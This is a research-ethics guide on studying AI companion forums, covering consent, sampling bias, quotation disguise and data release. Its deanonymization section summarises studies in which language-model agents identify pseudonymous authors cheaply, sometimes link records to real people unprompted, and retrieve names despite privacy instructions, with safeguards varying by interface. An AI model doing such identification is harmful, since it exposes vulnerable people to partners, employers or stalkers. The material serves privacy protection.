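Asking for consent only from the people researchers want to quote can bias the quotations. Members who are proud of their companions may agree readily, while those who feel ashamed do not reply, so a report could contain accurate totals but misleadingly cheerful quotations. Researchers should state how many people they asked and how many agreed, and can describe the missing experiences in general terms that fit many people.

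### Full consent and donated conversations

Individual consent is the normal standard for interviews and surveys, and the right one for private messages and members-only posts. It is hard to get from everyone on an existing public forum. Lobban and colleagues point out that using only the posts of people who consent breaks up conversations, since a reply may make little sense without the post it answers. Hudson and Bruckman suggest creating a new chatroom whose members know about the research from the start. That avoids the problem, but a working community is slow and expensive to build, and people may behave differently in it.

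Data donation avoids much of this, because people choose to hand over their own records. Moore and colleagues recruited through announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. In a survey, they asked participants to describe their experience and upload their chatbot conversations, and every question was optional. The Human Line Project, a support group, obtained individuals' consent for the records that came through it. The researchers used software to replace names, email addresses and phone numbers in the records with invented ones, and decided not to release the full logs.

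The researchers gave up some information to protect participants. They received no demographic details from the Human Line Project, and only four of the 19 participants supplied any. Those four were three men and one woman, aged 30 to 55. Readers therefore cannot tell whether young people or women are missing. The team also excluded eight logs that were not in English.

The wording of an invitation also shapes the sample. On the recruitment page for its project, SPIRALS, the team asks visitors whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. This is a sensible way to find severe cases, but it gives people who weren't harmed no reason to respond, and researchers need them for comparison. In a companion study, researchers could invite anyone who has used a chatbot intensively and ask about harm only after they have joined.

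People who donate their chat logs should be able to consent separately to analysis, quotation and later reuse. A donor may be glad for researchers to count the sycophantic replies in her logs but not want them to quote her declarations of love.

### When consent is in doubt

People in a delusional state may still be able to consent. Capacity depends on the decision and can change over time. It requires that the person can understand the study, weigh what it involves and communicate a choice. Nobody can judge this from a diagnosis, a strange belief about a chatbot or a few forum posts alone. But a belief can change what someone thinks they are agreeing to. A man convinced that he and ChatGPT have discovered new physics might donate his logs so that a university can confirm the discovery. He has not agreed to the study if the researchers plan to label his messages as delusional.

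Researchers can ask such a donor to explain the project in his own words, and tell him plainly that they may interpret the conversations differently from him. If he doesn't seem to understand, they should wait before analysing the logs. Even if he does, they should ask for his consent again some weeks later, when he may be calmer or see the episode differently.

Nobody should ask a person in a suicidal crisis to take part in research. The request serves the researcher at a time when the person needs help. Researchers also need to consider how they will respond to a disclosure before inviting one. Lobban and colleagues left the question about suicidal thoughts out of a depression questionnaire. They argue that it could be unethical to collect enough information to identify someone, such as an email address, but not enough to get them help. A data donation project has a similar problem, because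 an uploaded conversation may contain a suicidal message from the night before. Someone must read new submissions promptly, or the invitation must say clearly that nobody is monitoring them and where to find help.

For minors, US ethics boards normally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. On a companion forum, asking a parent could reveal what the teenager is hiding. Boards can waive parental permission in some cases where it would not protect the child, but an investigator without a board should not make that decision alone. It is safer not to contact suspected minors, quote them or follow their accounts. *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety*, which had a waiver of consent from an Australian ethics committee, excluded self-identified minors and detailed crisis narratives from its examples. Excluding self-identified minors misses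 those who don't give their age, so researchers should also leave out anyone whose posts suggest they are at school. Studies about teenagers need open recruitment and formal review.

Some of the logs in the study by Moore and colleagues came from relatives. A relative's consent carries the most weight after the person has died, but even then the logs may contain things the person deliberately kept from the family. Researchers should ask what the person would have wanted and whether other close relatives object, and should publish less than the family permits if the material is intimate. If the person is alive and has capacity, only that person can consent, even if a spouse is very worried. If the person lacks capacity, the relative needs legal authority to decide, which marriage alone may not provide. Researchers should also ask about any court case, because a spouse who offers logs during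 a custody dispute may have motives other than helping research.

Posts and logs also describe people who never joined the forum. A member can consent to the use of her own story, but not to an account of her husband's conduct or her daughter's illness. Researchers rarely need such details and should remove them. If the argument depends on the husband's conduct, they need either his consent as well or a less specific account.

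Finally, people regret what they wrote. Reagle's *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* shows that people who post under pseudonyms still sometimes want to take something back. In Fiesler and Proferes's survey, 64% of respondents were uncomfortable with researchers using a public tweet after its author had deleted it. An archive may contain posts that were deleted years ago, so researchers who use one should check whether a post is still online, both before close reading and again before publication, and leave it out if it is gone. The person may have deleted it for reasons unrelated to research, but leaving out one example does a study little harm.

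Deciding whether to include deleted posts in totals is harder. If people who are embarrassed by an intense attachment delete more posts than others, excluding deleted posts will make intense attachment look rarer. Researchers can report how many posts have disappeared without analysing their content. They should also tell consenting participants when it will become too late to withdraw, since a paper can't be fully recalled once it is published.

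### How consent can distort the results

Asking for consent changes who appears in a study, which can cause large errors. Suppose 200 of a forum's 1,000 authors have suffered harm from an AI companion. A researcher asks all 1,000 to take part, and 80 (8%) reply. The study's estimate of how common harm is will depend on how many of those 80 were harmed.

| Group | Harmed | Not harmed | Share harmed |
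|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Replies, if harmed authors are keener to talk | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Replies, if harmed authors are more reluctant | 4 | 76 | 5% |

In the middle row, 20% of harmed authors and 5% of the others replied. In the bottom row, the rates were 2% and 9.5%. The researcher gets 80 replies either way and cannot tell which row is closer to the truth. A larger forum would not help, because with 10,000 authors and the same reply rates, the researcher would get 800 replies and equally wrong percentages. If 40 of the 80 report harm and nothing is known about the other 920 authors, the true share of harmed authors could be anywhere from 4% to 96%.

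Studies also lose people after they consent. Lobban and colleagues received 2,901 consents but 1,554 completed surveys. They excluded 440 surveys that had taken less than five minutes, then removed responses that appeared to come from bots or repeat participants, which left 791. At the 12-week follow-up, 342 participants remained. The £10 vouchers may have attracted some of the fake participants as well as encouraging genuine ones. A project that pays for chatbot transcripts should expect some to be fabricated, because a language model can now write them in seconds.

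None of this justifies ignoring a refusal. Researchers can reduce the bias by keeping the invitation neutral and making participation easy, and report how many people they approached. They can also compare volunteers' accounts with totals for the whole forum, although the forum has its own biases. They should not try to find out how people who declined differ by searching those people's accounts.

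### How much consent a study needs

How much consent researchers need should depend on how badly exposure could hurt someone (sensitivity) and how easily a reader could find that person (traceability). The scale of the study determines whom they can realistically ask. If sensitivity and traceability are both high, researchers should get the person's own consent or leave the material out.

| What the study does | Sensitivity | Traceability | Scale | Whom to ask |
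|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes totals for a whole forum | Low to high | Very low | Thousands of authors | No individual member, but consult advisers or moderators |
| Closely reads and paraphrases posts on a small forum | Often high | Low, if the disguise works | Dozens or hundreds | Moderators, with a notice and an opt-out for members |
| Follows particular accounts for months | High | High | Usually dozens | Each account holder |
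| Quotes a post or tells a recognisable story | Often high | High | A few authors | Each author |
| Uses private conversations or members-only posts | High | Varies | Any number | Every participant |

More than one row of the table may apply to a project. A researcher who classifies 40,000 posts and quotes ten of them doesn't need individual consent to report totals, but should ask the ten authors for consent to quote them. A researcher who follows particular accounts over time should get consent even if she never quotes them, because her notes form a detailed profile that could leak. An ethics board might waive consent for such a study if the question is important and can't be answered by studying volunteers, but an independent investigator should not grant herself a waiver.

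The table has some exceptions. Researchers can omit a notice if there is good evidence that it would harm members, and they need not warn people who are organising threats against others. Researchers should include suspected minors and people in crisis only in totals, even if they would consent.

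## Judging whether authors can be identified

Researchers need to judge how easily a reader could identify a post's author, and they often overestimate how well a username hides that person. Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real person, or to another account of the same person. It used to take luck or hours of skilled work, so few people tried it on ordinary forum users. Language models can now do much of that work for a few dollars.

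### Routes from a post to a person

The simplest way to identify who wrote a public post quoted in a paper is to put the exact words into a search engine. This may turn up the original post, and the username leads to everything else the person has posted under it. Paraphrasing makes this harder but not impossible, as Joseph Reagle showed by tracing some quotations that researchers had disguised.

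A reader can also identify an author by combining small facts. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth together could single out about 87% of Americans. Forum posts rarely contain all three, but they may mention a city, a job, a conference and an unusual hobby. Each detail narrows the set of possible authors, and the combination is often unique, as Lermen explains in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary for general readers.

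Linking a person's accounts gives a reader more facts to combine. Someone may keep one account for her AI companion and another for local news and gardening. Neither account identifies her by itself, but a reader who connects them learns that the woman with the AI partner lives in a particular town and grows dahlias.

Family members and former partners can identify an author without technology because they know things that a stranger could not look up, such as the week of her operation or what she said when she left. A paraphrase usually keeps these details because they are the point of the story, so a husband may recognise his wife in a passage that no software could trace. The deanonymization experiments described here do not measure this kind of recognition, which may be the greatest danger for a member who hides her AI companion from the people she lives with.

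### What companion posts give away

Companion posts contain details that could help identify their authors by all these routes. Members often introduce their AI partner by name, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that some buy wedding rings or order merchandise to celebrate the relationship. Visitors to a member's home may therefore know the partner's name or face. In the study's largest theme, pictures of couples, about a fifth of the discussions marked anniversaries and other milestones. A spouse can check those dates against a calendar, though a stranger would learn little from them. A generated portrait may also resemble the member if she described herself accurately or supplied a photograph.

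Pseudonyms encourage candour, as Chang and colleagues also note. Members are most open about their feelings when they write about their own bot. By contrast, Fabes found no emotional language in 85% of posts about bots in general.

A single post about a companion can also lead to its author's wider posting history. For *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship*, Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026) reconstructed two years of Reddit activity for more than 3,000 highly engaged users of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. They collected over 67,000 submissions, an average of about 22 per person, and found that this activity extended to communities about pornography, emotional support, gender and gaming. Someone who identifies a member from a post about her companion may also learn about her sexual interests or an illness she discussed elsewhere.

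Exposure could damage a member's marriage or career, and it could also put them in physical danger. For someone who has escaped an abusive partner, the worst consequence could be that the partner learns where she lives.

### The experiments by Lermen and colleagues

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can identify people from what they write. It reports recall, the share of findable people whom a method correctly finds, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. A method that guesses only when the evidence is strong will have high precision but may have low recall.

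One experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It declined to name anyone in almost all the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

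Two smaller tests on Reddit showed how much the result depends on what people write about. Among 25 users of academic forums, the agent identified 52% at 72% precision. Among 36 people who had posted about careers in software, it identified 25% at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the second group was harder to identify because many of its comments were generic and did not mention employers or projects.

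The team also used Anthropic's published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, in which identifying details were partly redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already linked 6 of 24 of these interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the scientist. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and judged that their agent correctly identified nine. For two others, the agent proposed a match that the interview contradicted. The researchers had no list of true identities, so they checked the matches by hand and could not be certain of the count.

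Further experiments asked whether a model could match two profiles of the same person. In one, the researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both on r/movies and on at least one smaller film forum. They treated each user's activity in the two places as two separate accounts. The model saw only which films people had discussed, their apparent ratings and the dates. With precision set at 90%, recall rose steeply with the number of films that a user had mentioned in both places:

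| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% |

The average is low because almost half the users had only one film in common. An average for a whole forum can therefore be misleading about the people who post most, whom researchers are also most likely to quote.

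Starting again with a new account may not help much either. In another test, the researchers split the histories of 5,000 active Reddit users into earlier and later halves, with a one-year gap between them. Their method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

A jealous partner or a stalker starts from a known person and looks for that person's account. To simulate this, Lermen and colleagues started with LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, recall was about 55% among 89,000 candidates and 68% among 1,000. Someone who already suspects which forum a person uses has fewer accounts to search, so a small companion forum may offer less protection than Reddit as a whole.

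### Why the results may not apply to everyone

Most of the people in these tests were probably easier to find than a typical forum member. The Hacker News users had chosen to publish their identities, so they may have been less careful about other details than people trying to hide, and those details could remain after the obvious identifiers were removed. In the film test, both profiles came from one account, and two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart would probably have less in common.

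Every search in the main matching tests also had a correct answer among the candidates. In practice, a member may have no second account or may never have put her real name online, and a method that always returns a match will then name the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues examined this problem using the earlier and later Reddit histories. They calculated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer, their method could still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, because it could return no match when the evidence was weak.

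The researchers argue that these biases inflate recall but should not make wrong guesses more common outside the tests, provided that the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A later paper, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that it always is. It compared 15 configurations of AI models, most with web search. The six strongest got 89% to 97% of their high-confidence names right. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 44% of its "high" confidence names right, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash's precision at the highest confidence level fell from 99% to 55% without web search. A person using one of these models at home may not know how far to trust its answer.

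### What later studies found

Wen and Li also extended the interview test to all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, including those with people outside science, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). This rate is much lower than nine in 33, mainly because Lermen and colleagues had selected scientists who described their own research. Most people describe work that can't be matched to a publication.

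For their main experiment, Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best configurations correctly named 47% to 48% of these people. Three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% without searching the web. Wen and Li warn against treating these figures as estimates for the general population, because everyone in the test had a public profile.

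The researchers then used software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. At least one model could still identify the subject in 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and the years it lasted. On a companion forum, an illness, a family crisis and the month of an AI wedding could together identify someone in the same way.

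In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that a model may not need a profile or a search to identify an author. They gave models single Reddit comments, all written after 22 September 2026, and asked for the author's username. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 31% of the comments. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released less than two months before Fable, was right for 17%. The models had apparently learned to recognise people from their earlier writing in the training data.

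Fable identified the username behind only 2% of comments by people who had posted nothing else in the same subreddit over the previous year. The figure was 13% for those with up to 50 posts and 69% for those with more than 500. It also varied between subreddits, from 13% on a forum about anthropology to 79% on one about a programming language, so the rate on a companion forum may be far from the average. A username can be enough to reveal the rest of someone's history, even though it is not a legal name.

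Authors have little control over this kind of recognition. Deleting a post does not remove what existing models have learned from it. When Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite the comments in a less recognisable style, Opus's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%, so rewriting reduced the risk but did not remove it. Companies' safeguards are also uneven. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 comments through Claude Code, a tool for programmers, but for only 14 of the same comments through Anthropic's API.

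Researchers could even identify someone by accident. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked records to real people during ordinary tasks, without being asked. The agents also traced some redacted chatbot conversations to specific individuals, which matters for projects that collect donated chat logs. Instructing models to protect privacy only partly solves the problem. When Wen and Li did this, models often withheld the person's name, but in 37% of those cases they had already retrieved it. A team that uses a model to summarise posts should therefore turn off the model's web access.

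### If a forum had 3,000 authors

Suppose someone applied a method as accurate as the one in the film test to a forum with 3,000 authors. At 8.5% recall, it would match 255 authors correctly. At 90% precision, it would produce about 283 matches in total, 28 of them wrong. The other 2,717 authors would have no match.

This assumes that every author has a second profile to find. If only 300 of them did, the method would make about 26 correct matches. If it still made mistakes at the same rate per author, there would again be about 28 wrong matches, and more than half of all its matches would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect:

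precision = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of authors who have a match to find. Among these authors, T is the share the method matches correctly, and F is the share it matches to the wrong person. Among the authors who have no match, N is the share it matches to somebody anyway. In the example, π is 0.1, T is 0.085, and F and N are both about 0.0094, so precision falls from 90% to about 47%. Setting N equal to F is a guess, since nobody has measured either on a companion forum. A more cautious method would make fewer mistakes but also find fewer people.

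The figure of 255 comes from the film test and is not a sound estimate for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI or any other companion forum. The test linked two sets of Reddit posts and did not produce legal names. It also left out anyone who had not mentioned at least one of the same films in both places. But the model was given only opinions about films, whereas companion posts may mention a workplace, an illness or a child's age, and newer models are better at recognising writers. These differences affect the figure in opposite directions, so nobody knows whether the number for a companion forum would be higher or lower. Even at a rate of 8.5%, 255 is a lot of people to expose.

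The 28 wrong matches would also hurt people. A man who has never used an AI companion might have to explain to his wife or employer why someone has published his name beside a stranger's sexual confession. He would struggle to prove that he didn't write it, because a real author might deny it too. Wen and Li looked at cases where a model's search results included the right name but the model chose another answer. In 81.6% of these, it named the wrong person. Researchers should therefore not protect an author by inserting details that point to somebody else.

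Imitation could make false accusations more convincing. Desai and colleagues asked Opus to write comments in the style of users it had already identified from their real comments. For 45% of these users, Opus later attributed at least one of its imitations to the real user. The researchers did not test whether human readers would be fooled, but a member could find it hard to disown an invented confession written in her style.

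### A risk assessment for each passage

A team should assess every passage it plans to publish about an individual, and every account it follows closely. It should ask who would look for the author, what they already know, what they would gain by finding her, and what she would lose. The table gives answers for an invented case in which a team wants to paraphrase a married woman's story. She has told her forum, but not her husband, that she held a wedding with her chatbot a month after an operation.

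| Who would look? | What do they already know? | What would they gain? | What would the author lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her husband | The date of the operation, her habits and perhaps the chatbot's name | An explanation for her behaviour, or evidence for a divorce | Her marriage, or time with her children |
| A colleague or employer | Her job, her town and when she was on sick leave | Gossip, or an excuse to dismiss her | Her reputation or income |
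| Someone who ridicules the forum | The forum's name and some of her other posts | Attention from other hostile users | Her safety, and the support of the forum |
| A journalist | The published passage and the name of the forum | A vivid story | Control over who hears about her life |
| A curious reader with a chatbot | Only the published passage | Very little | Possibly nothing, unless the reader shares her name |

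A team can keep the headings and replace the answers. It should add a row for anyone else the passage brings to mind, such as a violent former partner or a company the author has criticised. It should not average the risks across rows. Here, the curious reader poses little risk, but the husband could recognise the story even if it were reworded. The team should ask the woman for her consent, remove the operation and the wedding, or leave her out.

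A careful paraphrase may be enough if only strangers could identify the author and they would gain little from it. If the team doesn't know whether the author has a partner or what her employer thinks, it should assume that she has something to lose.

Two people should fill in the table separately, then compare answers. One should not have read the author's account, because someone who has followed it for months may no longer notice which details are unusual. They should assess the publication as a whole, since two harmless passages about the same woman may identify her when read together.

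Nobody should test the assessment by trying to find the author or by asking a chatbot who she is. A successful test would intrude on her privacy, which the team is trying to protect, and Reddit's rules forbid attempts to identify users. The team can test it on an invented post, or on one from a volunteer who has agreed to the test. It should date the assessment and repeat it just before publication, because a model released in the meantime may be able to identify an author whom earlier models could not.

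## Collecting, quoting and sharing posts

A researcher who copies a forum post creates a second record of it, which can leak or survive after the author has deleted the original. The GDPR requires data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal information than is needed to answer the research question. Collecting less also reduces what a team must later disguise and what someone could steal.

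### Collecting no more than the question needs

Researchers can answer some questions without the text of posts. In *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, Reagle studied how often people delete their posts on three advice forums. A program checked at least twice a day for 100 days whether each post was still online, and Reagle did not read the posts.

Other questions need text, but only from a small share of the posts collected. Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 posts and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between a user and a companion. Even if every interaction came from a different post, about 97% of the posts went unused after that step. A team in this position can delete the unused text once it has checked that the extraction works.

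Collecting people's whole posting histories is the hardest to justify. Coppolillo and Ferrara identified the roughly 3,000 people who had posted or commented on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI more than five times. They collected everything these people had submitted anywhere on Reddit since January 2023, 19 months before the forum existed. The posts came from 2,048 subreddits. They used software to estimate each user's gender from their writing and to score the posts for toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language.

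Coppolillo and Ferrara argue that researchers who study a single forum will miss some behaviour. About 16% of the users had also posted in communities about men, women or gender politics, and they were more hostile there than on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The users' posting histories could also help members by contradicting the stereotype that AI romance mainly attracts resentful men. Hostility was rare overall, and about 63% of the users appeared to be women.

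However, much of the study could have used less data. To map how people moved between communities, the researchers needed only the date of each user's first post in each subreddit. They could have sorted the subreddits into broad types and discarded the names. The gender estimates created personal information that users had not supplied, and they were not very reliable. Only 67% of the researchers' labels for whole subreddits matched an outside data set. The researchers could have asked users for their gender in a voluntary survey instead.

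The published tables are also more detailed than the argument requires. One gives the number of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI users in each of 16 named subreddits, including counts of four and seven. Statistical agencies routinely withhold counts this small, because someone who already suspects that an acquaintance is in the group may learn something new about her. Another table lists toxicity scores for what appear to be individual users' moves between named subreddits. The first version of the paper has no ethics statement, so readers cannot tell how the researchers weighed these risks.

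A team can justify collecting people's posting histories when it is studying how the same people change over time, but it may not need the text of their posts. For example, a study of whether people leave hobby forums after they begin using a companion needs only dates and types of forum. The team would need text to study whether people's writing becomes more despairing, and following individual accounts that closely normally requires the account holders' consent.

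### Deleted posts and images

Archives contain many posts that their authors have since removed. In August 2022, Reagle checked posts from the previous March and found that users had deleted about 48% of those on the three advice forums, 32% on 14 forums about subjects such as depression and addiction, and 20% on technology forums. Most deletions happened within a day or a week of posting, and after about 40 days users deleted only a few posts per day. Nobody has published a comparable rate for companion forums.

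Reagle also interviewed 30 people, most of whom had recently deleted a post. Ten had deleted it because they feared exposure, and nine because they had their answer or the problem was over. Of the 17 who discussed archives, 11 had not known that a deleted post might survive in one. Most were not worried by this, as long as nobody could connect the post with their other activity or identity. But only about 7% of the people Reagle contacted replied, and those most alarmed by a stranger's interest in their deleted posts were probably among the least likely to reply.

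The simplest precaution is to collect posts at least a month after people wrote them, when most of the posts that authors regret will already be gone. Waiting matters most after a company withdraws a model, when grieving members may write things that they remove a few days later. Researchers who use an archive cannot rely on its records alone to identify deleted posts. Aghakhani and Rezapour removed deleted posts from their archive data, but an archive may have copied a post before its author deleted it, and that copy would not show the deletion.

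Pictures are harder to disguise than words, and an image search can lead back to the original post. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, even traced one post through a picture that the published study had only described. A team can usually record what a picture shows, such as a wedding or a holiday, without downloading it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues reproduced several members' pictures in their paper, but they could have illustrated the same styles with new images labelled as invented.

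### Sending posts to commercial language models

Researchers now often use language models to sort posts, and many of the best models run on a company's servers. Aghakhani and Rezapour used keywords to reduce 3.5 million posts from mental health forums to 572,734. They then used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to screen those posts and found 6,206 about using AI for support. The keyword filter kept most posts from being sent to OpenAI, but the company still received more than half a million, nearly all of which were irrelevant to the study.

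If researchers use a company's AI tool to analyze posts, the company may keep copies for a while, even if users delete the originals. Researchers should therefore read the company's terms on storage and training before sending anything. In Europe, they usually also need a contract that limits what the company may do with the data. They should remove usernames, links and companions' names before sending posts, and should never paste posts into a personal chatbot account.

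Researchers can avoid sending posts to an outside company by running a downloadable model on their own computers, as Agarwal and colleagues did with Meta's Llama 3.3. The results may be somewhat less accurate. Aghakhani and Rezapour tested five models on 100 posts that they had labelled by hand, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and wrong labels. The three commercial models averaged 0.67 to 0.70, and the two downloadable ones averaged 0.59 and 0.60. The gap changes with each generation of models, so a team should try a local model on its own task before deciding it needs a commercial one.

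Paid annotators also see posts. Agarwal and colleagues checked their model's output by showing samples to annotators hired through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Checking is necessary, but team members can do it, or annotators can work in a system that does not let them copy the text.

### How well disguise works

A team that wants to publish a passage has to decide how much to change. Amy Bruckman, one of the researchers behind the chatroom experiment on consent, described several degrees of disguise. Light disguise hides usernames and some details but may keep exact quotations, so an outsider could probably identify people with a little effort. Heavy disguise avoids any quotation that a search could trace and adds some false details, so even someone determined to find the author would probably fail. Moderate disguise combines features of both.

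Some researchers go further and write a composite, which merges several people's posts into one, or an invented example, which describes no real person. Annette Markham, who co-wrote the Association of Internet Researchers' 2012 guidelines, has argued that careful fabrication can be the most ethical choice. But a composite can create false evidence. If one member lost her job and another thought about suicide, merging their posts suggests that job loss and suicidal thoughts are connected. Invented examples can help explain what a category means, but they cannot show that anyone belongs in it. Researchers should label composites and invented examples, because readers who discover a fabricated quotation later may suspect fraud.

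Reagle tested how well researchers had disguised the posts they used in 22 published studies of Reddit. Three studies quoted posts exactly but left out usernames, and 19 claimed to have reworded them. Reagle found at least one original post from each of the three studies with exact quotations and from 11 of the 19 others. In total, Reagle located the sources of 38 of the 41 exact quotations and roughly 53 of the 135 reworded passages (39%). Four of the studies used posts that users had since deleted.

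Many of the failures were careless. In several studies, researchers promised to reword quotations but left some passages unchanged. In one, they added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and in others they changed only punctuation, or names and places. One researcher reworded five quotations well enough that the searches failed, but printed the titles of the discussions they came from, which allowed Reagle to find all five.

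Reagle interviewed ten of the researchers, and some explained how the mistakes had happened. One team had added and removed quotations over several rounds of revision, and each member probably thought someone else had paraphrased them. Another researcher had considered the risk carefully in the ethics application but perhaps ran out of time when writing the paper.

Of the eight studies that withstood the searches, some drew on a dozen or more forums or left their forums unnamed, one covered ten years, and one relied mainly on interviews. A study of a single companion forum over a few months has none of these advantages, so it needs heavier rewording for the same protection. Testing the disguises also helped, but only if it was thorough. One researcher had checked each disguise with a general search engine, but Reagle still found 12 of the 17 originals with narrower searches.

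Reagle examined a small set of studies by hand, so the percentages are not failure rates for Reddit research in general. Reagle also ran the searches before language models could recognise some authors by their style, so disguises that would have been safe then may no longer protect the people quoted.

### The case for exact words

Researchers often quote posts exactly despite these risks. Proferes and colleagues reviewed 727 Reddit studies and found direct quotes from users in 28.5% of them and explicit mention of paraphrasing in 2.5%.

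The strongest reason to quote posts exactly is accuracy. If a researcher claims that a member sounds dependent on her companion, readers can judge the claim only if they see what she wrote. Sometimes the wording is the evidence, as in a study of whether people call a chatbot "he" or "it". Paraphrase also puts members' experiences into outsiders' language, which is a particular problem here because outsiders often describe these members with contempt.

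Some people want credit for their posts. One researcher whom Reagle interviewed had named two well-known Reddit users, who welcomed the attention. Another had printed usernames in earlier work, influenced by a presentation about a site whose users saw themselves as creative developers and preferred to be credited. That researcher would probably not do so now because the internet has changed.

A companion forum is much more like a support group than a showcase for creative work, and a quotation from one can spread far beyond the paper that first printed it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quoted one member's declaration of love for a chatbot, and Futurism's *MIT Researchers Release Disturbing Paper About AI Boyfriends* used the member's exact words as a subheading. The researchers aimed to reduce stigma, but they could not control how a news site used the quotation.

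Exact quotation is best limited to members who have agreed to be quoted, and to rules and announcements that moderators wrote for the public. Interviews also let members speak for themselves. If a member describes to a researcher an experience she has already posted about, the researcher can quote her at length because no search engine has indexed the conversation, although people who know her may still recognise the story.

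### Disguising an invented post

The following post is invented, and nobody has published it on a forum:

> I named him Corvin after the lighthouse keeper in my gran's stories. When they switched the old model off in February he forgot our Sunday crossword, and I sat in the hospital car park in Leeds and bawled like I'd been widowed twice.

A team that wants to use this post as evidence of how members react when a company withdraws a model could revise the passage as follows.

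| Draft | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original without the username or the companion's name | Fails, because nearly every word is still searchable |
| 2 | I called him Marcus after a lighthouse keeper in my grandmother's tales. When they turned the old model off in February he forgot our Sunday crossword, and I sat in a hospital car park in York and cried like I'd been widowed twice. | Fails, because 15 words in a row match the original |
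| 3 | A member wrote that her companion forgot their weekly crossword after the February shutdown. She cried outside a hospital and felt as if she had been widowed a second time. | No more than two words in a row match, but her family could recognise the crossword, the hospital and the bereavement |
| 4 | One member compared her grief to a bereavement after her companion stopped remembering a routine they had shared. | Could describe many people |

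The second draft resembles many of the disguised passages that Reagle traced to their sources. It also moves the scene to York, which doesn't protect the poster if the rest is searchable and might cast suspicion on a woman there. With the third draft, a search engine probably wouldn't find the original post, but the poster's sister would probably still recognize who wrote it.

This example can't be tested with a search because the original was never online. For a real post, someone who did not write the disguised version should check whether search engines or archives return the original, using the disguised wording along with any other details in the publication, such as the forum and the year. They should check only whether the search leads to the post the team already has, and should not try to identify its author.

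The team also needs to test whether a disguised quotation keeps its original meaning. *Reddit Research Ethics* (Reagle, 2023) summarises an experiment in which two researchers put ten quotations from fictional posts through automatic rewording services and asked 19 people to judge how faithful the results were. The researchers recommend replacing unusual words and rearranging sentences, and they consider testing essential whatever the method. A team can run a similar test by asking a colleague who has not seen the original what the disguised passage claims.

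The fourth draft leaves out the humour and the possibility that the author really is a widow. It also leaves out the hospital, which might have mattered. If she was ill, the shutdown may not have been the only reason for her distress, but if she works there, the car park is irrelevant. Adding that she was "already going through a difficult time" would present a guess as a fact. Without the date, the draft also loses the link to the company's decision, which was the reason for using the post.

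The team can restore that link by reporting how many posts mentioned the shutdown, how many of those described grief, and how often authors mentioned illness or another loss. The counts then support the argument, and the disguised passage only illustrates a reaction. If the argument depends on this particular woman's circumstances, the team should ask her permission or leave her out.

### Releasing the data

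Other researchers cannot check a study properly without some access to its data, and journals increasingly expect authors to share it.

| What the team shares | What others can check | What happens if an author deletes a post | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post text without usernames | The labels and the statistics | The text remains in every copy | A search leads back to the account |
| Post identifiers | The labels, for posts that are still available | The text disappears from Reddit but may survive in archives | Each identifier leads straight to a post |
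| Labels without identifiers | The statistics only | The label remains | A rare combination of labels may point to one person |
| Text under controlled access | The labels and the statistics, for approved researchers | The team can tell recipients to delete it | A recipient loses the data or breaks the agreement |

Agarwal and colleagues plan to publish an "anonymized" set of posts together with the harms and signs of behavioural addiction that their model inferred. This is the riskiest kind of release because a reader could still search for a post's text, find its author, and link that person to the model's sensitive inferences. It is unclear whether the team has released the data.

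Aghakhani and Rezapour promised to share identifiers and labels but no text. According to the university's record, they shared the data set, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support on Reddit* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026), on the public repository Zenodo on 24 February 2026. It covers all 5,126 posts and appears to follow this plan. Leaving out the text gives people some control over their posts, because those they delete can no longer be retrieved from Reddit. The drawback is that the usable data set shrinks over time and loses the posts people regretted.

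Identifiers protect authors less when labels accompany them. The labels in this data set include the risks an author described and the strength of the bond with the AI expressed in the post. Anyone can use an identifier to find a post that is still online and read the label as a judgment of its author. The team could have published the labels without identifiers and given the identifiers only to researchers who applied for them.

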